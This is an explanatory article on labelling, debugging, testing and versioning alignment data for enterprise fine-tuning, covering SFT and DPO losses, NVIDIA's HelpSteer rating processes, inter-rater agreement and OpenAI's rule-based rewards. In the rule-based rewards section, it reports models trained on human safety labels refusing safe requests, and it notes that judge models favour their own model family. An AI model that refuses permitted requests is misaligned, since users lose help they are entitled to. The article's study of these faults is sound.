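# Managing alignment data for foundation models: labelling, debugging, testing and versioning data in enterprise fine-tuning

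## What alignment data is and why companies need it

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Companies that build products on one often find that it writes fluent answers that break company rules or use the wrong names for things. Some of these companies fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model a company starts from is called the base model. The data used for fine-tuning is called alignment data. It consists of the instructions, reference responses, ratings and rankings that make a model behave as its owner requires. *Foundation Model Engineering* (Ran, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares such a dataset to source code. Developers state the behaviour they want through example inputs and outputs,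 and training "compiles" the examples into a model. If the comparison holds, somebody has to maintain the data for as long as the product runs.

Companies need alignment data because of how language models learn. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text, so it learns what text usually looks like. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how researchers build alignment data, describes this objective as largely unrelated to helpfulness, honesty and safety. A very probable sentence can still be the wrong thing to tell a user. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

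Vendors do a lot of alignment training before they release a model, so a company rarely starts with one trained only to predict the next token. But vendors can't supply the requirements of one particular customer. Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant on its website. Company policy forbids the assistant to tell anyone that the insurer will pay, because only a claims handler may decide that. The tone should be sympathetic but not chatty. The insurer uses the term "escape of water" in its documents where most people say "burst pipe". Every answer has to end with one next step, because other software reads that line. A model trained on home insurance advice from the internet will often get some of this wrong.

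### When a prompt or a document search will do

The insurer should probably start by writing its rules into the prompt. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, recommends writing tests of the output, then prompting the model with clear instructions and a few examples, fine-tuning only for some uses, and running the tests again. According to the guide, prompting may be all a company needs. Even a company that only uses prompting needs some alignment data, because it can't test answers without deciding what a good answer is.

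Companies can supply facts separately through retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a collection of documents when a question arrives and passes the relevant passages to the model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, calls this the default for questions about company documents that the vendor never trained on. It also warns that reliability then depends on the search, because a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. For the insurer, the policy wording and the size of the excess belong in a document store because they change at every renewal, and a fine-tuned model would keep repeating last year's figures.

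OpenAI lists four other reasons to change the weights: a company can use more examples than would fit into one request, shorten its prompts to pay less per call, train on sensitive data without including it in every request, and get a small, cheap model to do one task well. The case for fine-tuning has weakened as base models have improved. The software company Tessl reported that OpenAI, which is closing its own fine-tuning service, told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. An insurer that wanted only a fixed closing line would have less reason to fine-tune in 2026 than in 2023, though one that handles millions of messages on its own small model still has a reason to do so.

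### One customer's question as four kinds of data

A customer writes to the claims assistant: "A pipe burst under my sink while I was away. Does my policy pay for a new floor?" Here are two possible answers.

> Answer A: "I'm sorry about your kitchen. Your policy has a section on escape of water, and a claims handler will decide whether it applies to the floor. Please photograph the damage and start a claim with the form below."

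> Answer B: "Good news! Your policy pays for burst pipes, so go ahead and order the new floor."

The simplest record pairs an instruction with a reference response. The instruction is the customer's message and any standing rules the assistant works under. The reference response is an answer that someone at the insurer wrote or approved for the model to learn. In this example, the insurer would store the question and Answer A.

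A rating scores a single answer. A labeller might give Answer B four out of five for clarity and one out of five for compliance with company policy. Separate scores preserve the reason for a verdict. In this case, they show that B is clearly written but promises something company policy doesn't allow.

A preference pair holds two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. The insurer would store the question, answers A and B, and a label marking A as better. A ranking orders three or more answers, and a ranking of four contains six pairs. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is a large part of their appeal. For example, a claims handler can usually choose between two drafts faster than she can write one.

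Older machine learning needed much less from labellers. A system that sorts incoming messages needs one class label per message, such as "water damage", from a fixed list. A short script can check whether two labellers chose the same label and whether that label is on the list. These checks don't work for free text. One good answer to a customer might begin by telling her to turn off the water, and another might share hardly a phrase with it. *Rethinking Software Engineering in the Foundation Model Era* (Hassan, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that generated text often has more than one correct answer, and that the correct answers can differ drastically.

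A is better than B only because the insurer's rule is that a claims handler decides. A labeller who had never read the rule might well prefer B, because it at least answers the question. Whether a label is right therefore depends on a written policy. If the insurer later lets the assistant approve small claims, some correct labels will become wrong even though nobody has changed the data. Labels that contradict the labelling instructions, or that someone would change after a careful second look, are usually called label noise.

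### What training does with the data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce reference responses. It adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y$ is the reference response, a sequence of $T$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The model with weights $\theta$ gives $y_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose that after the words "Your policy" the base model gives a high probability to "pays" and only 0.02 to "has", the next word of Answer A. That token adds 3.91 to the loss. If training raises its probability to 0.60, it adds 0.51.

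Nothing in this loss mentions Answer B. To teach a model from comparisons, researchers need an assumption about how preferences arise, and most use the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y_w)\big)}{\exp\big(r(x,y_w)\big)+\exp\big(r(x,y_l)\big)}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_w$ (the winner) to answer $y_l$ (the loser) for prompt $x$, where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good answer $y$ is, $\exp$ is the exponential function, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, labellers prefer each answer 50% of the time. If one reward is higher by one, they prefer that answer about 73% of the time.

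The older way to use preference pairs has two stages. Developers first train a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers in line with the labellers' choices. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from its original behaviour. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can badly affect the result.

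Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the same penalised goal, whose best possible solution $\pi^*$ has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

In this expression $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and normally the one that SFT produced. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the new model to the reference. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, far too expensive to compute. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It cancels when one subtracts the reward of one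 answer from that of another answer to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ is the change in the winner's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the loser. The average is now over the preference pairs in $\mathcal{D}$.

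As an invented example, let $\beta=0.1$ and let the reference model give the insurer's Answer A a log-probability of −60 and Answer B a log-probability of −25. Training begins with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. After some training, A's log-probability has risen to −57 and B's has fallen to −32. Now $\Delta_w=3$ and $\Delta_l=-7$, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(3+7)=1$ and the loss is 0.313.

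B is still the more probable string, partly because it is shorter. The loss measures how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model's, regardless of which answer is now more probable. It would also be 0.313 if A had fallen by 2 and B by 12. A preference pair records only which answer is better, so an insurer that paired two bad answers would still see the loss fall. This is one reason to run SFT on approved answers first, as Rafailov and colleagues do. Where no SFT model is available, they build the reference model by training on the winning answers. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the reinforcement-learning method at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

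Wrong labels matter so much because their influence grows as the model learns the rule they contradict. Under the same formula, each pair changes the weights in proportion to a factor that measures how far the model is from ranking the two answers as labelled. In the example, this factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27 for the correctly labelled pair. If a labeller had marked B as the winner by mistake, it would now be 0.73, nearly three times as large.

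Developers can use ratings with the same methods, either by pairing a high-rated answer with a low-rated one or by training a reward model directly on the scores. Song also describes a newer method, group relative policy optimisation, which samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can reduce the cost of fine-tuning. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices, together called an adapter, inside the attention layers. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, this cuts the number of weights to train by a factor of 100 to 1,000, with a small loss in quality.

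A judge model is a language model that labels or grades answers in place of a person. Song reports that judge models tend to favour longer answers, the answer they read first, and text from their own model family.

### The problem as engineers at Huawei set it out

For a company, most of the work is producing and maintaining the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, which the formulas take as given. Hassan and colleagues list "managing alignment data" first among ten challenges for FMware, their term for software built on foundation models. They divide the work into labelling, debugging, testing and versioning.

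Labelling produces the reference responses, ratings and pairs. In 2024, the group judged it still too expensive and slow. In research they cite, people still had to produce more than half of the labels by hand when using active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples most worth labelling manually. Labelling by written rules or with a strong model takes less effort, but they warn that dropping human labels altogether risks a worse model.

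Debugging means finding the examples that caused a fault, such as which of several thousand records led the claims assistant to start promising new floors. With simpler models, engineers could use regression to find and exclude harmful data points. For foundation models, researchers have tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. Hassan and colleagues consider the existing tools a poor fit because alignment data lacks structure and the models are opaque.

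Engineers test whether a changed dataset improves the model and whether the model keeps its earlier behaviour. To check that earlier behaviour, they use a regression test, a fixed set of checks rerun after each change. Versioning identifies each state of the dataset and records what changed and why, so that the insurer can tell which version produced the assistant that customers used in March. Versioning also has to keep up with updates to the base model. Ran and colleagues put the average gap between updates to OpenAI's models at two weeks, compared with nine or ten weeks for the Linux kernel, and point out that updating a base model can force an update to every fine-tuned model built on it.

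Two gaps in knowledge make all four tasks harder. First, a company seldom knows what its base model was trained on. If the insurer tests its assistant with published exam questions for claims handlers, the questions may already be in the base model's training data. This is called contamination, and a high score would then prove little. Second, Hassan and colleagues found it hard to estimate how much high-quality data a given use needs, which made it hard to plan a budget or a schedule.

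The proposed remedy is a "data IDE", analogous to the integrated development environment in which programmers write, run and debug code. It would combine automatic labelling with human review, let experts write labelling rules, and flag inconsistent or biased records. It would also merge the judgements of several labellers and track the licences on outside data. The intended users include domain experts with no training in software engineering, such as the insurer's claims handlers.

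Huawei had built part of this. Its platform, FMArts, contained a studio for alignment data with mostly automatic labelling, a review process and support for debugging the labels. Finding biases, ensuring compliance and testing the finished data were still "a work in progress", according to the group's paper. The paper later describes the studio as having "enterprise-grade compliance measures", which is hard to reconcile with unfinished compliance work. FMArts also had version control for its "assets", but the paper defines these as agents, prompts and workflows, and does not include datasets.

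The group based the catalogue on literature surveys, conversations with industrial and academic leaders, customer meetings, and its own work on FMArts and client systems. It offers no measurements of what alignment data costs or how often it fails. Its one case study barely involves alignment data. Three developers spent five days building a customer-support assistant for an online retailer, and the account describes prompts, agents and workflows around two existing models, but no new fine-tuning data. The assistant closely resembles the insurer's and the customer was satisfied, so the case is better evidence that prompting can be enough than that alignment data is a bottleneck.

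### What later studies add

*From Cool Demos to Production-Ready FMware* (Rajbahadur, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) returns to the subject with a wider set of sources, including meeting notes from an enterprise AI project with 43 member organisations, conference reports, blog posts and academic papers. It identifies three recurring problems with alignment data. Data quality is low, which makes outputs untrustworthy. Coverage of the domain is also low, which can bias outputs. The insurer would have this problem if its examples included many burst pipes but no subsidence. Finally, companies estimate data volume badly, and too little data gives a poor model while too much wastes money. The paper's phrase for this, "inbound and outbound data volume", could include traffic through the running system as well as training examples.

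According to the synthesis, more training data doesn't guarantee that a particular fault goes away, and features that used to work can break. Testing and versioning therefore matter even to a company that is happy with its labels.

This lends some support to the 2024 catalogue, but it isn't independent. All four authors also worked on the earlier paper, and their experience with FMArts is again among the sources. They did no formal coding, the systematic tagging of source material that lets others check a grouping, and they acknowledge the risk of subjectivity. They also spend only a sentence or two on each of the three data problems. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), a thesis from outside Huawei, describes similar problems from a research perspective: preference data is expensive to collect at scale, and often noisy or lacking in diversity.

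*What Slows Down FMware Development?* (October 2025) provides an outside check on the whole catalogue. Wang, Zhao and Godfrey collected 146,570 issues, which are developers' public bug reports and change requests, from 669 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They sorted most of these into 15 categories, using a language model where developers had left no label. On a sample of 200, the model agreed with human judgement 86% of the time. They then ran topic modelling, which groups texts by shared vocabulary, on the two largest categories, bug reports and core functionality.

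The paper concludes that the issues confirm many of the challenges in the catalogue by Hassan's group, including brittle prompts, fragile infrastructure, model adaptation and teamwork. It also names concerns that appeared less often than the catalogue would suggest: hallucination at run time, closed-loop evaluation, reliability, security and compliance, and internationalisation. Alignment data is on neither list. The nearest topic is training with pre-trained models, which made up 10.8% of the core-functionality issues and had the longest median time to resolution in that group. That topic covers dataset management as well as training loops, checkpoints and convergence, so the figure doesn't measure how common labelling problems are.

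The study's method partly explains this gap. None of the 15 categories is about data, and the topic modelling covered only a little over half of the issues. The topics grouped under data concern batch sizes, file loading and tokenisation. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers report problems on GitHub while users complain elsewhere, and they caution that closed industrial systems may differ from open projects. Both points probably apply more strongly to alignment data. Labelling tends to happen in annotation tools, spreadsheets and contracts with outside firms, and the results are usually confidential, so an insurer that found 300 wrong labels in its claims data would be unlikely to report them in a public issue.

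## How NVIDIA commissioned human ratings for HelpSteer

Most labelling is done privately under contract, but NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has been unusually open about its own. It publishes the HelpSteer datasets for training reward models, along with its instructions to raters and an account of what it discarded. The first HelpSteer, from 2023, relied on 200 raters and a single rating per answer. The second attempt was much more careful, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail from start to finish.

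### Prompts and answers

Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. NVIDIA kept only what the users had typed, because commercial providers restrict what others may do with their models' output. It added a few prompts of its own for summarising, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text, tasks that are common in companies but rare on ShareGPT. The raters had no particular skill in code or foreign languages, so NVIDIA filtered out prompts that involved either.

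To get a variety of prompts, NVIDIA also used software to group them into about 1,000 topics and drew equally from each. A language model then scored every prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, and NVIDIA gave the most complex level double weight in the sample. About 29% of the samples were follow-up questions in longer conversations, for which an in-house model wrote the missing assistant turns.

Each prompt received two answers from different sources. NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which ranged from 8 to 340 billion parameters, generated 86% of the answers. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, generated 8%, and people working for the labelling vendor Scale AI wrote the remaining 6%.

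### What the raters did

Scale AI supplied about 1,000 raters, all in the United States. They scored every answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness is the overall rating. Complexity and verbosity describe the answer without judging its quality, so a 4 for verbosity means only that the answer is long.

The guidelines settle cases that a sensible person could decide either way. In one example, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence saying there are none gets 3, although it is equally correct.

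Three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people rated it, so answers had 3.41 raters on average. NVIDIA then kept the three scores closest to one another. Scale AI had at least two people review each rating and removed raters who consistently disagreed with the rest. Finally, NVIDIA dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness scores were still more than two points apart.

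The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. It leaves out about half of the individual ratings collected, so a company that copied this process would have to buy about two ratings for each one it used.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Inter-rater agreement is a measure of how closely different people score the same item. A simple percentage of matching scores is misleading, because two raters who give nearly everything a 3 will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. NVIDIA used the quadratic-weighted version, in which a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one:

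$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of answers that the first rater scored $i$ and the second scored $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two had scored independently, which is the first rater's total for $i$ times the second rater's total for $j$, divided by the number of answers.

As an invented example, two claims handlers at the insurer score 20 draft answers from 0 to 2.

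| | Second handler: 0 | Second handler: 1 | Second handler: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First handler: 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| First handler: 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| First handler: 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

The two handlers' scores match on 15 answers, differ by one point on four and differ by two points on one, so the top of the fraction is $4\times1+1\times4=8$. The bottom uses the counts we would expect by chance. For example, we would expect $5\times6/20=1.5$ answers in the cell where the first handler gives 0 and the second gives 2. Over the whole table, we would expect 9.6 answers with scores one point apart and 3.6 with scores two points apart, so the bottom is $9.6+4\times3.6=24$. Kappa is therefore $1-8/24=0.67$.

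Suppose the insurer deletes the one answer with a two-point gap. The same calculation on the remaining 19 answers gives 0.82, although neither handler has changed a score or understood the policy any better.

The same thing can happen in a real dataset, which matters for reading the agreement figures that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer2.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
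|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After changes to the process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping disputed samples | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Better instructions probably explain part of the first rise in agreement. For example, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified whether raters should consider earlier turns when judging coherence, and how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. But the same stage also included removing untrusted raters and keeping the three closest scores, and the figures don't separate these effects. Agreement on coherence may have stayed low because nearly every answer was coherent, and kappa tends to be low when scores hardly vary.

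### Ratings compared with rankings

NVIDIA had also asked the raters to compare the two answers directly. After scoring both, they said which was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers but couldn't declare a tie, because NVIDIA wanted them to look for small differences. They also had to explain their choice in writing, and wrote about 100 words on average. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released these labels and used them to test whether scores or comparisons give better training data.

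Agreement on the raw comparisons was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when the team kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three were still far apart. Dropping pairs whose labels averaged to a tie raised it to 0.878. The whole increase came from discarding labels and pairs, so a company buying labels should ask its vendor for the raw figure as well as the final one. The published figures don't show whether requiring raters to write reasons increased agreement.

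NVIDIA tested the data by training reward models on it and evaluating them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right when it scores the better answer higher. The same base model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, 66.1% after training on the first HelpSteer, and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has more than ten times as many pairs. HelpSteer2 also contained answers from stronger models, so its higher score can't be attributed to labelling alone. NVIDIA's largest base model scored 92.0% after training on HelpSteer2, the best result on the leaderboard in June 2024.

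NVIDIA compared the formats using the newer Llama 3.1 70B. Training on helpfulness ratings alone gave a RewardBench score of 93.0%. Training on rankings alone gave 92.7% when it used the strength of each preference, and 91.5% when it used only which answer had won. Training on ratings first and rankings second gave 93.7%, and a further adjustment of the weights raised this to 94.1%, the top score in October 2024. Differences of a few tenths of a point are unreliable because the team used RewardBench scores to pick the best of several saved versions of each model.

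The format mattered more when the team used the data for DPO. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a system's answers with those of a baseline. Llama scored 38.1 on it before DPO and 40.4 after DPO on the rankings. When the team turned the helpfulness ratings into pairs and used those for DPO, the score fell to 32.6. Ratings lose information that DPO needs. Raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. But a ranking can't show that both answers are poor. The insurer should probably ask for both ratings and rankings, since a rater who has just scored two answers has already done most of the reading needed to rank them.

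The written reasons were less useful for training. A model trained to write them before choosing scored 88.1%, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0%. The reasons are still useful for checking why a rater chose an answer.

### Specialist raters for HelpSteer3

By 2025, NVIDIA wanted labels on subjects it had previously filtered out. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons of answers from 17 models, covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and code raters needed work experience as software engineers. Scale AI recruited the raters for everything except the non-English comparisons, which a second vendor, Translated, handled. Agreement between raters was 0.890, again after filtering.

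RewardBench was no longer much use because the best models scored above 95% on it. NVIDIA's model from the previous October had scored 94.1% on RewardBench but scored 70.7% on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark where a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word. A reward model trained on part of HelpSteer3 reached 82.4%. Another, which wrote a critique before giving a score, reached 85.5% when the team averaged 32 attempts, but each attempt took more than a hundred times as much computation.

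A reward model trained only on the expert raters' code comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, another benchmark, which is close to chance. Wang and colleagues suspect their own guidelines, which told raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark counts only correctness. This is a reason for the insurer to decide what the assistant will have to do well, and only then write instructions for raters.

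### Why careful raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement between annotators to the data, the task and the annotators themselves. Prompts can be ambiguous, instructions can be unclear, and annotators make mistakes and have different backgrounds and preferences. Some of this variation is random, but some is systematic, so a model could learn to predict that part.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those on samples that NVIDIA had dropped. In 24% of the pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In a small sample of these disagreements, length played a part in 44%, formatting in 32%, errors in the answers in 24%, taste in creative writing in 22%, and ambiguous prompts in 22%. A pair could have several causes. Errors can lead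 to disagreement because raters may miss a mistake or differ over how much it matters. One ambiguous prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", for which one answer described a database server and the other displayed a command prompt. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of about 0.58.

In a second dataset, raters also disagreed over whether a model should refuse a risky request, and how. These disagreements are about values, so more training might not settle them. A lack of expertise is easier to fix. If a rater prefers the insurer's Answer B because she doesn't know company policy, one sentence in the guidelines would be enough to correct that.

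### Averaging disagreement away or keeping it

When NVIDIA's team read early feedback for HelpSteer3, it found that a rater who disagreed with all the others tended to be mistaken, which supports filtering out such ratings (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3*). Filtering also improved results in the earlier experiment on rankings. Putting the disputed samples back lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using every rater's label instead of the three closest to each other lowered it to 92.3%.

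But RewardBench treats one answer in every pair as better, so it can't reward a model for recognising that people are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could tell divided pairs from pairs on which raters agreed, using a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 0.48. One that predicted a spread of scores for each answer scored 0.58 and was just as good at picking the preferred answer. The gain is modest and was measured on a model with 8 billion parameters.

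Ignoring disagreement can also distort testing. The same study found that a judge model gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations of an ambiguous prompt, but 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. If the insurer's policy is to ask users for clarification, such a judge would give the assistant lower scores for following it.

Unlike the creators of a public dataset, a company can decide what the right answer is. If the insurer's raters disagree about whether the assistant may promise payment, the insurer should write down the rule and have them relabel those answers. If they disagree about how sympathetic the assistant should sound, it can treat the pair as a tie. Either way, it should store the individual labels, because an average hides what the raters disagreed about. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, and researchers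 later found wrong ratings in HelpSteer2 despite the filtering.

### Sending prompts to a labelling vendor

Public data would be little help with the insurer's main task. The HelpSteer3 guidelines told raters to skip requests for insurance advice, so they would have skipped the question about the burst pipe. The insurer would need labels on its own customers' messages, and if it hired a vendor, the vendor's raters would have to read them. NVIDIA asked raters to flag names, addresses and phone numbers, but raters have to see these details to flag them. That may be acceptable for conversations that users chose to share, but an insurer should remove such details before sending messages to a vendor, or have its own staff do the labelling.

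Another risk is paying for human ratings that actually come from a language model. NVIDIA banned raters from using language models, and both vendors took steps to enforce the ban. High agreement between raters is weak evidence that they complied, because two raters who consult the same chatbot will also agree closely. A better check would be to have claims handlers label a few hundred answers first, then mix those answers into the vendor's work.

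For another part of HelpSteer3, NVIDIA asked contractors to revise answers according to other people's written feedback. Wang and colleagues report that early on, these editors often ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Their edits tended to shorten the answers, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. NVIDIA had tasks redone and used some of the bad edits as the rejected answers in preference pairs.

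Vendors may also differ in ways a buyer can't easily see. Scale AI's raters mostly gave clear verdicts in HelpSteer3, while Translated's more often called one answer only slightly better. NVIDIA's team thinks the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the foreign-language prompts were easier. An insurer that changed vendors halfway through a project could see a similar shift in its labels even if its policy stayed the same. To find out why, it would need both vendors to rate some of the same answers.

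## Replacing hand labels with written rules at OpenAI and after

When a company changes its policy, it has to find every label that the change has made wrong. OpenAI had this problem with the labels it used to teach chatbots which requests to refuse. In one experiment, raters compared answers to people who had mentioned self-harm and favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no help to someone in another country. Giving raters new instructions doesn't fix the existing labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and proposes instead writing the policy as small rules that a judge model applies during training.

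### How rule-based rewards work

OpenAI's researchers started from two documents. A content policy sorted requests into categories, such as asking for criminal advice or for a summary of a news story about a crime. A behaviour policy specified whether the model should comply, refuse briefly, or decline with sympathy for each category.

They broke the behaviour policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or criticism of the user's morals. Rules then rank combinations of these propositions. An ideal brief refusal contains only an apology and a statement that the model can't help. A refusal that includes a lecture ranks lower, and an answer with forbidden content ranks lowest.

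The judge model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. Mu and colleagues found that models were more accurate when judging individual propositions than when rating an answer against the whole policy. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the judge's prompts. The largest judge then got 93.6% of the propositions right, while the smallest got 43.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

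The judge's estimates are added to the score from an ordinary reward model, which had learned only from ratings of helpfulness:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y)=r_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here most of the $\phi_i(x,y)$ are the judge's probabilities that proposition $i$ is true, given prompt $x$ and answer $y$. A few are probabilities for whole ranks, such as "ideal". The weight $w_i$ sets how much each $\phi_i$ counts.

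To fit the weights, a model wrote four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request it should refuse, it wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The rules already rank these answers, so nobody had to label them. For every pair in which $y_w$ should rank above $y_l$, the fitting procedure reduces this loss:

$$\max\big(0,\;1+r_{\text{total}}(x,y_l)-r_{\text{total}}(x,y_w)\big)$$

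The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. In an invented example, the ordinary reward model gives 2.0 to a refusal that lectures the user and 1.5 to an ideal refusal, so the loss is 1.5. If the proposition about criticising the user gets a weight of −2 and the judge is certain that it applies only to the lecture, the lecture's total falls to 0 and the loss falls to zero. Each type of response has only 18 to 23 weights, so a laptop can fit them in minutes. About 300 prompts per category would have been enough.

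### The comparison with human labels

For the baseline, OpenAI sent the same safety prompts to annotators who had been doing similar work for months. The annotators rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. OpenAI then trained models about the size of GPT-4, and researchers evaluated the models' answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
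|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. A company that considers one unsafe answer worse than several needless refusals might prefer the model trained on human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, 99.8% of that model's answers were free of unsafe content, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with rules.

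The human labels also had a fault that better instructions might have prevented. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts had a needless refusal among their low-rated answers, so the reward model was trained on few examples of a refusal rated below another answer. The team added refusals by hand and trained again, and the table shows the retrained model's results. Some of the remaining gap may come from this dataset.

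OpenAI also trained a smaller model on outdated safety labels, and the model refused too many safe requests. Adding the rule-based reward to the outdated reward model cut these refusals by 10% and made the answers safer. When a policy changes, rules can therefore make up for some old labels before anyone replaces them.

Mu and colleagues expect the method to work less well for tasks such as essay writing, where quality is hard to break into simple statements, and suggest combining rules with human preferences for those tasks. The insurer could easily write a proposition for "ends with one next step", but would find it harder to write one for "sympathetic but not chatty".

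### When one clause of the insurer's policy changes

Suppose the insurer decides that its assistant may approve claims for escape of water up to £500, while a claims handler still decides everything else. Here are five invented preference pairs from its dataset.

| Customer's claim | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Better under the old policy | Better under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe, £300 | Refers to a handler | Approves | 1 | 2 |
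| Burst pipe, £4,000 | Refers to a handler | Approves | 1 | 1 |
| Burst pipe, no amount given | Refers to a handler | Approves | 1 | 1 |
| Stolen bicycle, £300 | Refers to a handler | Approves | 1 | 1 |
| Burst pipe, £200 | Refers to a handler politely | Refers to a handler rudely | 1 | 1, but both are now wrong |

If the insurer labelled by hand, its records contain the "1" and perhaps a rater's comment, so somebody has to find the claims for escape of water, read the amounts and relabel the pairs. Searching for "burst pipe" would return four of these five pairs, only one of which needs a new label, and would miss any pair where the customer wrote "leak" instead.

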